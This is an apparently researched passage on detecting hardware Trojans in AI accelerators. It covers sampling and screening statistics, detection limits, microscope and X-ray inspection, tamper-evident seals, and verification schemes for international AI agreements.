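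These figures assume a perfect inspection. If the inspector recognizes an altered chip only 80 percent of the time, the sample of 2,600 has about a 90 percent chance of exposing the tampering. Raising that chance back to 95 percent requires inspecting about 3,240 chips. If the lot contains only one altered chip, inspecting every chip gives at most an 80 percent chance of finding it.

An inspector who checks 300 chips from a delivery of 10,000 and finds nothing wrong can conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that at most about 98 of the 10,000 are altered. That is reassuring if the concern is a careless counterfeiter selling in bulk, but hardly so if it is someone who needs only three compromised accelerators in a particular data center. If the inspector has to dissect the chips, a search for ten altered ones would destroy a quarter of the delivery.

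### What a flag means when few chips are altered

Non-destructive screening avoids the sampling problem because the engineer can measure every chip. The difficulty is then false alarms. Suppose a screen has a detection rate of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Among the 10,000 chips it flags 8 of the 10 altered ones and about 100 of the 9,990 unaltered ones, so only about 7 percent of the flagged chips are altered. In general,

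P(altered, given a flag) = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F)

where p is the prevalence, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate.

A stricter limit makes a flagged chip more likely to be altered, but it also misses more altered chips. For normally distributed readings, detecting 80 percent of altered chips with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent requires a detectability of about 3.2, meaning that the alteration shifts the reading by about 3.2 standard deviations. The table applies different limits to that alteration.

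| Limit, in standard deviations | Unaltered chips flagged | Altered chips flagged | Flagged chips that are altered, if 10 in 10,000 are | Flagged chips that are altered, if 100 in 10,000 are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 1% | 80% | 7% | 45% |
| 3.1 | 0.1% | 53% | 35% | 84% |
| 3.7 | 0.01% | 29% | 74% | 97% |

A screen with many false alarms can still be very useful for choosing which chips to dissect. The loosest limit in the table flags about 108 chips, of which 8 are altered. An inspector who dissected 33 of the 108 at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding an altered one. Sampling from the whole lot would take about 2,600 dissections to reach the same chance. This advantage disappears for alterations too small to measure.

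A second test also helps if its errors are independent of the first test's. If such a test had the same two rates, it would flag about six altered chips and one unaltered chip among the 108 already flagged. But repeating the first test would mostly flag the same chips again, because each chip's process variation is fixed. If the first test measured power, the second should measure something else, such as the delay of a signal path.

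### What it costs to run many tests

Every additional test gives an unaltered chip another chance to be flagged. Freescale measured roughly 1,500 parameters per die. If the test on each parameter had a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent and the tests were independent, an unaltered chip would pass all of them with probability 0.999¹⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.22, so about 78 percent of unaltered chips would fail at least one test.

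The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of tests. To flag no more than 1 percent of unaltered chips with 1,500 tests, the engineer allows each test a rate of about 0.0007 percent, which raises the upper limit from 2.3 to 4.35 standard deviations. An alteration that shifts one parameter by 3.2 standard deviations then has a 12 percent chance of exceeding the limit, down from 80 percent. The shift would have to be 5.2 standard deviations to have an 80 percent chance again.

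An engineer who wants to avoid any false alarm in the lot needs an even stricter correction. Ten thousand chips with 1,500 readings each give 15 million chances for a false alarm. Keeping the probability of even one at 5 percent requires a limit of 5.8 standard deviations, which would catch only 0.4 percent of chips with the same alteration. The six-sigma limits that factories use are about this strict.

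Real tests overlap, so the 78 percent figure is probably too high. If all 1,500 tests measured exactly the same thing, only 0.1 percent of unaltered chips would fail. An engineer with enough trusted chips can measure the overall false-alarm rate instead of assuming independence. Choosing a few relevant tests beforehand also helps, as it did at Freescale.

Testing many points also produces false alarms when an engineer compares entire lots. Each recording in Lecomte and colleagues' electromagnetic experiment contained 10,000 points in time, so a test at the usual 5 percent level at every point would find about 500 differences between two sound lots. Their adaptive threshold reduces these false alarms, but its estimate of normal variation has to leave out a window of 2,000 points around the point under test, because even one clock cycle of extra activity can disturb many neighbouring points.

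Engineers who can tolerate some false flags have a gentler option. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are false. It uses each chip's P-value, the probability that an unaltered chip would read at least as high. The engineer sorts the P-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one for which

P-value ≤ q × rank / N

where q is the share of false flags the engineer will accept. That chip and every chip with a smaller P-value are then flagged. With q at 20 percent and ten altered chips among 10,000, each shifted by 3.2 standard deviations, the limit would typically fall near 3.8. It would flag two or three of the altered chips, so most of them would still escape.

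### Knowing that a lot contains altered chips

An engineer may be able to tell that a lot contains altered chips without knowing which ones they are. *Testing for sparse normal means*, a set of lecture slides on the statistics of rare signals, distinguishes between detecting a signal, estimating the share of items that carry it, and identifying those items. Detection can be enough for a buyer to reject a delivery, but someone who has already installed the chips also needs to know which ones are altered.

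*Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (David Donoho and Jiashun Jin, 2004) presents a test for the first question. The idea and the name come from the statistician John Tukey. Donoho and Jin's 2015 review, *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, retells his story of a young scientist who runs 250 tests and is pleased that 11 are significant at the 5 percent level. A senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average.

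Higher criticism applies the same reasoning at many levels of strictness. At each level α, the engineer counts the chips with P-values at or below α and calculates

HC(α) = √N × (share of chips flagged − α) / √(α(1 − α))

HC is the excess of flags over the number expected by chance, in standard deviations. In Tukey's example, HC is −0.43. The higher-criticism score for a lot is the largest HC over the range of levels, so nobody has to guess the best limit in advance.

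For the lot with ten altered chips shifted by 3.2 standard deviations, the average score at the 1 percent level is 0.8, because 8 extra flags are hard to notice among 100 false ones. The average rises to 1.7 at 0.1 percent and 2.9 at 0.01 percent, where the engineer expects one flag and sees about four. Taking the maximum over many levels also raises the scores of clean lots, so the engineer needs a fairly high threshold. In Donoho and Jin's simulations, the threshold is about 3.2 for a 5 percent false-alarm rate and about 4.0 for 1 percent. These figures are for a version of the test that ignores P-values below 1/N because they make the score unstable. The average of 2.9 is below both thresholds, so the test would often miss this lot.

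The method is more impressive when there are many altered chips with weak effects. Donoho and Jin simulated a million readings in which about one in a thousand was shifted by two standard deviations. The scores were clearly separated from those of simulations with no shift. With a limit of 3.5 standard deviations, chance would produce about 233 flags among a million unaltered chips, and the shifted readings would raise the total to about 299. The excess of 66 is more than four times the standard deviation of the number of flags expected by chance, which is strong evidence that something is wrong. Yet only 22 percent of the flagged chips would be altered, and 93 percent of the altered chips would not be flagged.

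### The detection boundary

There is a limit to what any test can detect, however clever it is. To describe it, Donoho and Jin write the prevalence and the shift in terms of the number of chips:

prevalence = N^(−β)

shift = √(2r × ln N)

A larger β means rarer alterations, and a larger r means stronger ones. As N grows with β and r held constant, a good test eventually makes almost no errors if r is above the detection boundary, and no test does much better than guessing if r is below it. Yuri Ingster first proved this, and Jin later did so independently. The boundary is

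r = β − 1/2, for β between 1/2 and 3/4

r = (1 − √(1 − β))², for β between 3/4 and 1

Higher criticism reaches this boundary without knowing either β or r. Identifying individual altered chips requires a larger shift, with r above β.

If ten of 10,000 chips are altered, the prevalence is 0.001, so β is 0.75. The detection boundary is at r = 0.25, a shift of √(0.5 × 9.21), or 2.1 standard deviations. Identification requires r = 0.75, a shift of 3.7 standard deviations.

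| Altered chips among 10,000 | Shift needed to know that some are altered | Shift needed to identify individual chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| 30 | 1.6 | 3.4 |

These asymptotic values describe what happens as the number of chips grows without limit, and they are too optimistic for a real delivery. If ten chips have a shift of 2.1, on average only about 0.6 of them exceed the limit at 3.7 standard deviations, along with one unaltered chip. The engineer would struggle to tell this lot from a clean one. Donoho and Jin acknowledge that the transition is not perfectly sharp for finite N, but report that it is fairly narrow when N is reasonably large.

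Identification can also leave many altered chips in service, even when most flags are correct. With a shift of 3.7, the same limit flags about five of the ten altered chips and one unaltered chip. The shift would need to be about 6 to give a 90 percent chance of catching all ten at that limit.

At this prevalence, higher criticism also has no asymptotic advantage over checking only the most extreme reading. According to the theory in the 2004 paper, the two methods have the same detection boundary when β is at least 0.75, and higher criticism does better only when altered chips are more common. If a delivery of 10,000 accelerators contained a few altered ones, an inspector would probably do about as well by dissecting the chips with the most extreme readings, which would also show whether each dissected chip was altered.

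### How much depends on the tail of the distribution

All these thresholds assume that the readings of unaltered chips follow a normal distribution whose centre and spread the engineer knows exactly. A small error in these assumptions can produce as many flags as tampering. At the 0.01 percent level, 10,000 clean chips should produce one flag. If the engineer uses limits from earlier production and the spread has since grown by 10 percent, the clean chips should produce 3.6 flags, about as many as the lot with ten altered chips.

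Estimating the spread from the current lot avoids that error, and a few altered chips hardly affect the estimate. But the assumed shape of the tail can still be wrong. Student's t distribution with ten degrees of freedom looks much like the normal curve in the middle but has heavier tails. If the readings followed that distribution with the same standard deviation, the 10,000 clean chips would produce about ten flags.

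Results from genetics suggest how much the assumption can matter. Donoho and Jin applied higher criticism to measurements of 3,571 genes from patients with two types of leukaemia. Assuming the readings were normally distributed, they calculated that the probability of getting such a high score by chance was about 5 in 100,000. When they shuffled the data to create a reference without that assumption, the probability was about 1 in 100. Both results suggest a real difference between the two types, but the second is weaker evidence because its probability is 200 times higher.

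Higher criticism may not be the best method when the tails are heavier. Arias-Castro (2018), in *Detection of Sparse Mixtures*, found that it does not reach the detection boundary when the tails follow a power law, which shrinks much more slowly than the normal curve. A scan statistic, which searches for an interval containing more readings than expected, reaches the boundary. According to Donoho and Jin, strong correlation between readings also causes problems for higher criticism, although a modified version can exploit the correlation if the engineer knows it accurately. Readings from dies in the same part of a wafer are likely to be correlated in this way.

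Measurements from the altered chips may also have a different spread. Cai, Jeng and Jin's *Optimal Detection of Heterogeneous and Heteroscedastic Mixtures* derives a detection boundary for this case. An alteration that affects some chips much more than others can be easier to detect than its average effect suggests, because the most affected chips lie further from the rest of the population.

An engineer can avoid assuming any particular shape by comparing each chip directly with trusted ones. Donoho and Jin describe a method from disease surveillance that does this with past case counts. For chips, it would be

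P-value = (number of trusted chips with higher readings + 1) / (number of trusted chips + 1)

The smallest P-value possible with 1,000 trusted chips is about 0.001. The example lot was easiest to detect at the 0.01 percent level (0.0001). To reach that level, the engineer would need 9,999 trusted chips measured under the same conditions, and few buyers are likely to have that many.

### Altered chips sent to one customer

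The guarantee from random sampling applies only to the population sampled. Suppose the manufacturer's inspector dissects 300 of 10,000 accelerators, and an attacker arranges for all ten altered ones to go to a customer who buys 100. The inspector has a 26 percent chance of finding one. But the inspector's report describes the average customer, while 10 percent of this customer's chips are altered, a hundred times the rate in the whole lot.

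The customer can therefore find the alteration much more easily. A random sample of 25 from its own 100 chips has a 95 percent chance of including an altered one. With the earlier rates of 80 and 1 percent, about 90 percent of the customer's chips flagged by a statistical screen would be altered, instead of 7 percent. However, the customer does not know that it is a target and might dismiss a flag that would be a false alarm for nearly everyone else.

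Substitution after inspection is worse, because even a perfect examination of all 10,000 chips at the factory would miss a chip that someone later swapped in during transit. The trackers reportedly hidden in selected shipments suggest that such access is realistic.

One way to counter targeting is to prevent anyone from choosing which chips a customer gets. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of notes from a cryptography workshop, outlines such a scheme for chips that protect secret computations. The manufacturer first lists every chip in a public register. Inspectors then use a public source of random numbers to select chips for destructive analysis, and publish their results. A second random draw assigns the remaining chips to buyers.

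Random assignment of chips to customers would force a targeted attacker to alter many more chips. The attacker would have to alter about 295 of the 10,000 to have a 95 percent chance of getting at least one to a customer who receives 100. The 300 dissections would then have only about a 1 in 9,000 chance of missing all the altered chips. Random assignment is probably the strongest defense against targeting before delivery, but it works only if the chips that arrive are the ones in the register.

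The workshop participants did not finish a protocol. They worried that inspectors might be careless or dishonest, and suggested testing them by including deliberately altered chips among those inspected. If an inspector found all 20 of 20 test chips, the 95 percent lower bound on the detection rate for that kind of alteration would be 86 percent. However, the manufacturer would have to help make the test chips, which could create new opportunities for tampering. It was also unclear how to match a partly destroyed chip to its registered identity, or how to settle a dispute when an inspector reported a chip as altered that was not on the test list.

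According to the notes, a buyer's own sampling may also not be enough if the buyer runs computations for others, because it has to convince customers who may suspect it of colluding with the manufacturer. Those customers would need to witness the selection and analysis of the chips, or choose an inspector they trust.

### Sampling at the point of use

Sampling chips after installation covers any tampering that happened before they were installed. Inspectors could select accelerators at random from the racks and compare them with trusted ones, or dissect them if the owner agreed.

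*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes random inspections of this kind for a different purpose, to check whether an owner has used AI chips for a forbidden training run. The inspector requests a specific chip, checks that the serial number matches, then reads the chip's records and looks for physical tampering. The inspection can take place in the data center or at a neutral site, and the neutral site may suit owners who do not want outsiders in their buildings.

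The serial-number check makes it harder to present a clean chip in place of the selected one. It depends on how reliably the number identifies the chip, as the servers with moved stickers show. Shavit has in mind a number burned into the chip, which is stronger evidence than a label. Taking chips to a neutral site also gives someone a chance to replace or alter them on the way there or back.

Tamper-evident hardware could close some of these gaps. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes counting the chips, using unique identifiers to confirm that the right ones are present, and checking that nobody has modified them. It rates the last check as easy if the chips are already tamper-evident. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes enclosures whose physical structure supplies an encryption key, so damaging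 the enclosure makes the information inside unavailable. For other safeguards that need power, the paper suggests supplying it continuously, even during shipment.

However, a seal on the processor may not protect the whole accelerator. The same paper identifies risks in the memory chiplets, the interposer that connects them to the processor, and the connections to the rest of the system. A seal also does not reveal alterations made before sealing.

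### Repeated sampling

An operator can also spread inspections over time. If ten altered chips stay in a fleet of 10,000 and an inspector examines a new random 300 every month, the chance of having missed all ten is multiplied by 0.737 each month. After ten months it is just under 5 percent. That takes 3,000 inspections, compared with about 2,600 in a single round, because the inspector sometimes selects the same chip twice. If only one chip is altered, it takes more than eight years to reach a 95 percent chance of finding it.

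Repeated inspections must leave the chips usable, since dissecting 300 a month would destroy more than a third of the fleet in a year. This approach also assumes the altered chips stay in place. If someone installs ten altered chips after each inspection and removes them before the next, repeated inspections will miss them. Irregular, unannounced inspections make such swaps harder to plan.

Shavit's estimates show why repeated sampling works much better against some threats than others. In his table, the owner has 100,000 chips and the goal is a 90 percent chance of catching a forbidden training run within 30 days of its end.

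| Computing used by the run | Inspections needed per year |
|---|---|
| 4,030 H100s for a year | 60 |
| 314 H100s for a year | 771 |
| 10 H100s for a year | 24,300 |

A very large training run needs many chips, so random inspections will soon select one of them. But an attacker who wants to steal data may need only one altered accelerator in the right place, which is a rarer case than any in this table. More routine inspections are unlikely to find that chip at a reasonable cost.

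### Weighting by the harm one chip could do

The remaining reply is to inspect some chips more often than others. If h is the harm an altered chip could do, p the probability that an inspector selects it and q the probability that the inspection recognizes the alteration, then

expected undetected harm = h × (1 − pq)

Suppose 100 of the 10,000 accelerators handle especially sensitive work, and an altered chip among them could do 100 units of harm, compared with one unit for an altered chip elsewhere. If an inspector samples 300 chips uniformly, each chip has a 3 percent chance of inspection, so an attacker who alters a sensitive chip can expect to do 97 units of undetected harm. If the inspector instead examines all 100 sensitive chips and 200 of the others, ordinary chips still have a 2 percent chance of inspection. With perfect inspections, an attacker who alters a chip can then expect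 to do at most about one unit of undetected harm.

The benefit depends heavily on how reliably inspectors recognize altered chips. If they recognize only 80 percent, each sensitive chip still carries 20 units of expected harm even when all of them are inspected, so those chips remain the best targets. Testing these 100 chips more thoroughly would then be a better use of money than inspecting more of the other chips.

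The operator cannot dissect the chips it uses for sensitive work, because it needs them intact, but it can assign accelerators to that work at random after they arrive. If ten of 10,000 are altered, there is about a 10 percent chance that at least one will be among 100 chosen this way, whereas an attacker who knew the assignment in advance could ensure that one was included. The operator also has to assign replacements for failed units unpredictably, or a single altered spare could go straight to the sensitive group.

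## From a flagged chip to a finding of tampering

A flagged chip has probably not been tampered with, because faults are common and altered chips are likely to be rare. An investigator can rule out other explanations one at a time, starting with inexpensive tests that leave the chip intact. Tests that require opening the chip come last because they destroy it.

### Ruling out innocent explanations

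| Step | Innocent explanations it can remove | What the investigator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the measurement | Noise, a passing disturbance | Time on the same machine |
| Move the chip to another machine | Cooling, power supply, cabling, server settings | A technician and a comparable server |
| Check firmware and provenance | Different software, earlier use, unrecorded repairs | Trusted firmware, purchase and repair records |
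| Compare with factory data | Process variation, differences between lots | The manufacturer's cooperation |
| Open and image the chip | Random manufacturing defects | A laboratory, the design files and a chip to sacrifice |

A screen picks out the highest readings, and these include many that noise happened to push up. If readings are normally distributed, an unaltered chip's second reading should on average be

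second distance = first distance × σ²process / (σ²process + σ²noise)

where both distances are from the population mean. If process variation and noise are equally large, a chip that first read 4 standard deviations above the mean will average only 2 above it the second time. A chip that reads 4 again needs another explanation.

The technician can then swap the suspect accelerator with an ordinary one from another server. If the odd reading stays with the server, the cause is probably the server's cooling, power supply or settings. This would have been a quick check on the two slow GPUs in the Frontera cabinet with the suspect cooling pump. If the odd reading moves with the accelerator, the cause is in the accelerator, but not necessarily in the processor die, because the swap usually moves the memory and voltage regulators too.

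Reinstalling trusted firmware is an easy way to test for a software cause, but it may erase evidence, so the investigator should copy the existing firmware first. If possible, the copy should come directly from the memory chip that stores the firmware, since a compromised device could supply a clean copy on request. Purchase and repair records may also explain the anomalous reading, for example by showing that the accelerator is older than the seller claimed. Missing records are only weak evidence of tampering, because many resold accelerators lack them.

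Factory data can show whether the chip already leaked as much current at wafer test. If it did, nobody added the leak in transit. The data can also show whether the chip's neighbours on the wafer leaked too, but neither comparison rules out tampering at the factory.

If none of these steps explains a chip's anomaly, the anomaly is real and lasting. It may still come from an ordinary defect that earlier tests didn't find, and telling a defect from a Trojan usually requires looking at the circuit.

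### The Bochum imaging test

In 2023, Endres Puschner and colleagues published a test of how well imaging finds altered circuits. They compared four manufactured chips with their design files, one chip each from 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre processes. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, they could not alter the finished chips, so one researcher changed the design files instead. The others then looked for mismatches without knowing what had changed or where.

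The researchers prepared the chips with chemical and mechanical methods and took several thousand electron-microscope images of the lowest layers. Software compared each standard cell in these layers with the design. It found 37 of the 40 changes and produced about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, where a speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells.

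*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, whose authors include three of the original team, re-analysed the same images with a method based on via positions. The paper gives results for 24 of the planted changes, in which one standard cell replaced another. The original method found all 16 others.

| Process | Cells replaced | Found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Found by the newer method | False alarms, newer method | Analysis time, newer method |
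|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 | 6 | 136 | 6 | 30 | About 5 hours |
| 65 nm | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | More than 5,000 | 6 to 7 hours |
| 40 nm | 6 | 6 | 11 | 6 | 16 | 7 to 9 hours |
| 28 nm | 6 | 3 | 343 | 6 | 91 | 25 to 27 hours |

The newer method did badly at 65 nanometres because it mistook bright specks in the images for vias. Its perfect detection rate is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers developed the method on images whose planted changes were already public. The samples are also small, so finding three of six changes at 28 nanometres is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 12 to 88 percent.

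### Time and cost on a full-size accelerator

The analysis times in the table include laptop computation and two to four hours of manual review, but not preparing or photographing the chip. According to the re-analysis, this kind of inspection needs expensive equipment and long operator hours. Tupe (2023) reports in *German Researchers Devise New Method to Detect Manipulations in Chips* that the original team inspected portions of two square millimetres. The H100's die is about 400 times that area.

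Imaging time depends heavily on the detail required. The University of Florida's *Lecture 11 Trojan Scanner* (2021) gives imaging times for a chip of 1.5 by 1.5 millimetres made in a 130-nanometre process. At 100 microseconds per pixel, the chip takes 32 seconds to image at the coarsest setting and almost 31 days at the finest, where the pixels are about 10 nanometres wide. If the time grew in proportion to area, one microscope would need about 30 years to image an H100-size die at the finest setting. Pixels five times as wide would cut this to about 15 months, but would probably blur neighbouring vias together on an advanced chip. Faster scanning and more microscopes would also shorten the time, but both have drawbacks.

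The number of false alarms also grows with the size of the chip. The 2023 test produced about one for every 3,000 cells. At that rate, an accelerator with 2 billion standard cells would produce about 670,000, and an analyst who spent ten seconds on each would need about 1,900 hours, roughly a working year. If the electrical tests give any hint of where to look, an investigator would therefore do better to image only that part of the die.

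### Gates that look the same

The misses at 28 nanometres could have come from poor images, which a better microscope would fix. The re-analysis tested this by combining up to 50 images of each type of cell, which removes most of the noise. It then measured the share of vias that coincide between cells of the same width but different functions. A score of 1 means that the via patterns are identical.

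The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 for the three older processes and 0.5 at 28 nanometres. Five pairs of cells at 28 nanometres scored 1, compared with one pair each at 90 and 40 nanometres and none at 65. An attacker who swapped the cells in such a pair would change the circuit's function but leave the via pattern unchanged. The researchers designed, but did not manufacture, a processor in which a very small number of these swaps disabled a security check.

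Sharper images of the same kind would not reveal these exchanges. Some microscope techniques can also show dopants, the impurities that control how silicon conducts, and may distinguish some of the pairs. But according to the re-analysis, uniformly good dopant images of a whole die would likely be expensive and difficult to produce.

Designers can address the problem with much less overhead by avoiding the ambiguous cells. Excluding all nine cell types from a 28-nanometre processor design increased its area by 0.013 percent and its power by 0.022 percent. An attacker could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would no longer match the cell the design called for. This remedy is very attractive for future accelerators but does not help with those already in service.

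### X-ray imaging of newer processes

X-rays can show a chip's internal layers without removing them one by one. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* describes imaging a commercial chip in three dimensions at a resolution of 4 nanometres. The chip was made with a 7-nanometre process, the generation used for Nvidia's A100, so the method can resolve circuits much closer to those in current accelerators than the circuits in the Bochum chips were.

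However, the sample was less than 5 micrometres across, and the researchers had to cut it out of the chip. Collecting the data took 40 hours, though an upgrade to the X-ray source could in theory reduce this to an hour, according to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024). An H100-size die would yield about 40 million such samples, so even at an hour each, one instrument would need more than 4,000 years to image them all.

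Other instruments can leave the circuit in one piece but show less detail. *LamNI* describes one for flat samples that can scan an area of 12 by 12 millimetres. It imaged a region about 50 micrometres across in a circuit from a 16-nanometre process, with a resolution of 18.9 nanometres. According to Physics Today, even 15 nanometres is too coarse for the transistors in modern chips. Levine, Alpert and colleagues (2023) describe an instrument that doesn't need a large X-ray facility in *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging*, but they demonstrated it on a 130-nanometre circuit and had to put a layer of platinum on the circuit's wafer.

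For now, X-rays are probably most useful for checking a suspicious spot that some other test has already located.

### What an image can prove

A mismatch between the circuit and its design is much stronger evidence of tampering than an odd power reading. Dust can break a wire or block a via, but it is very unlikely to turn one working gate into another. The main remaining innocent explanation is a late correction that nobody recorded. The investigator can test this by opening a second chip from the same lot. If it has the same mismatch, the change came from the shared files or masks, and the designer should be able to say whether it was intended.

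An image that matches the design is less conclusive. If the attacker altered the design files before the foundry received them, the chip will match those files. The re-analysis also cites earlier work in which changes to the doping altered a circuit's behaviour without leaving an obvious trace in the images.

Even a clear mismatch may not convince anyone else, because the analysis destroys the chip. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming* raises the possibility that an inspector could stop partway and keep the rest of the chip as proof. It also suggests watermarking the hardware, so that others could identify the remains, and doing the analysis in public, as in some vote recounts. A public analysis would make it harder to fake a finding, but it could also expose the manufacturer's trade secrets.

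### Tamper-evident chips in AI agreements

These problems are harder to settle when the inspector and the owner of the chips are rival states. Suppose two governments agree to limit AI development and let each other check their data centers. The host could alter its accelerators so that they give inspectors false information. The state where the chips were made could have hidden a backdoor in them.

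Scher and Thiergart's report *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes that cheaters are among the most capable states and may spend billions of dollars to evade detection. It describes two ways to track accelerators. Inspectors could visit data centers and count the chips, which is technically possible today, or each chip could report its own location and prove its identity with a secret key. Anyone who extracted the key could make another device pose as that chip.

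Existing accelerators are probably not secure enough for the second method. The H100 has such a key, but it is unclear how well the chip protects it, and existing chips do not appear to have gone through extremely rigorous testing. Scher and Thiergart estimate that better-protected chips would take at least two years to develop. A faster option is to put a small secure processor beside an existing accelerator and seal both in an enclosure that disables the accelerator if someone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart expect this to take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install.

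Checking for tampering then mostly means checking the seal. For the stages before sealing, the report proposes registering and monitoring the factories (fewer than 20 make the most advanced AI chips), letting each side evaluate the chip designs, and testing finished chips. The tests are meant to confirm that each chip contains the required security features. Confirming that it contains nothing else is much harder, and the report acknowledges that each side would still have to trust that the other had not put a backdoor in the secure processor or the enclosure.

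### Checking the results instead of the chips

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya advises researchers to give low priority to accelerators that two rival states could both trust. He points out that nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. In his scheme, each side should distrust any processor it did not make itself, even after inspecting it.

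His alternative is to check what the accelerators do. Simple devices on the data center's network links compute a hash of the traffic, a short code that changes if the data change, and send only the hashes to the inspecting state. The host keeps the data, and the inspecting state can later choose some hashes at random and require the host to supply the matching data to a sealed-off group of computers in its own data center.

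At least three sets of computers in the room repeat the calculation, one trusted by the host, one by the inspecting state and one by a third party. A result leaves the room only if all three agree. The fast processors that do the heavy arithmetic do not need to be trusted, because they are never given the host's claimed answer, so a compromised processor cannot simply copy it.

This reduces the need to know whether an accelerator contains a Trojan. If the Trojan changes a result, the repeated calculation should expose it, provided that the inspecting state selects that piece of work. The restrictions on outgoing traffic should stop it from leaking data. To cheat the check, an attacker would have to compromise three machines from different supply chains in the same way.

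Cankaya's design is probably the better fit for hostile states, since it does not require proving that an advanced chip is clean. But it is a draft, and many parts still need testing. The repeated calculations have to match exactly even on different hardware, and the three sets of computers give much less protection if they share a weakness.

The two proposals also overlap. Cankaya would use seals in addition to guards, cameras and random inspections. The simplest parts of his system, such as the glass fibre splitters that copy the traffic, contain no logic, so both sides can examine them under a microscope. He also suggests making them easy to swap so that an inspector can take any of them to a laboratory at short notice.

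### When cheating does not pay

Random inspection may deter cheating even if it misses most violations. Cankaya takes the condition from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell:

probability of detection × penalty > gain from cheating

If the gain from cheating is 10 units and the penalty for getting caught is 200, a detection probability above 5 percent is enough to deter it. In the earlier example, a perfect inspection of 300 out of 10,000 accelerators had a 3 percent chance of finding a single altered one, so the penalty would have to be more than 33 times the gain. With ten altered accelerators, the chance of finding at least one was 26 percent, and a penalty of about four times the gain would be enough.

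A state that wants to cheat secretly also has to evade detection every time. If the single altered chip stays in place and the inspector draws a new sample each month, the chance of selecting it within a year is 31 percent. Repeated sampling favours the defender, although the gain from cheating may also grow over the year. Cankaya notes that the attacker has the advantage of being able to rehearse on a secret copy of the monitoring system and use only the methods that worked.

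### Fault or violation?

The deterrence calculation assumes that everyone accepts a detection as proof of cheating, but a mismatch may also come from a cosmic ray that flipped a bit or an error in the checking software. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. Deterrence weakens if a cheater can dismiss a mismatch as a malfunction, but the agreement soon collapses if inspectors treat every malfunction as a violation.

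Governments cannot make up for weak evidence simply by raising the penalty for cheating. Suppose a state gains 10 units by cheating and has a 26 percent chance of being detected. The penalty must exceed about 38 units to deter it. If cheaters can pass off half of the detections as faults, the chance of punishment falls to 13 percent and the penalty must exceed about 77 units. But an honest state would face the same penalty if a real fault looked like cheating. If the agreement is worth 2 units a year to that state, it would do better to leave once its yearly risk of a false accusation exceeds about 2.6 percent.

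Cankaya proposes testing the system in advance, learning which false alarms are typical, and agreeing on a procedure in which the host discloses progressively more until both sides can settle the cause. He also suggests a limit on the number of faults in his checking system, above which suspicion is justified. A similar limit could apply to anomalies among the accelerators.

A limit high enough that honest sites rarely exceed it can also miss cheaters. If an honest site averages 10 independent faults a month, it will exceed a limit of 20 in about 0.16 percent of months, but a cheater whose activity adds three faults a month will exceed it in only 2.5 percent. Counting over a year with a limit of 153 keeps the honest site's chance of exceeding the limit at about 0.16 percent and raises the cheater's to nearly 60 percent. However, the cheater may then have a year to finish its work.

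### Who altered the chip

Proof that someone altered a chip does not show who did it, but the form of the alteration narrows the possibilities. A change in the masks points to someone with access to the design files or the factory, whereas a substituted chip in an otherwise genuine module points to assembly, shipping or repair. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* notes that a single person with access to the files could exchange standard cells without the rest of the factory taking part. Finding such a change would therefore not show that the foundry's management knew about it, let alone its government.

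Suppose a Chinese buyer opened an H200 and found a chip that did not belong there. The suspects would include the foundry, the packaging plant, the American laboratory that tested the accelerator, the shippers and the buyer's own staff. Readings taken at each handover could show when the accelerator changed, if the parties trusted one another's instruments. Without those readings, the buyer could prove that the accelerator was altered but would have little evidence of who altered it.
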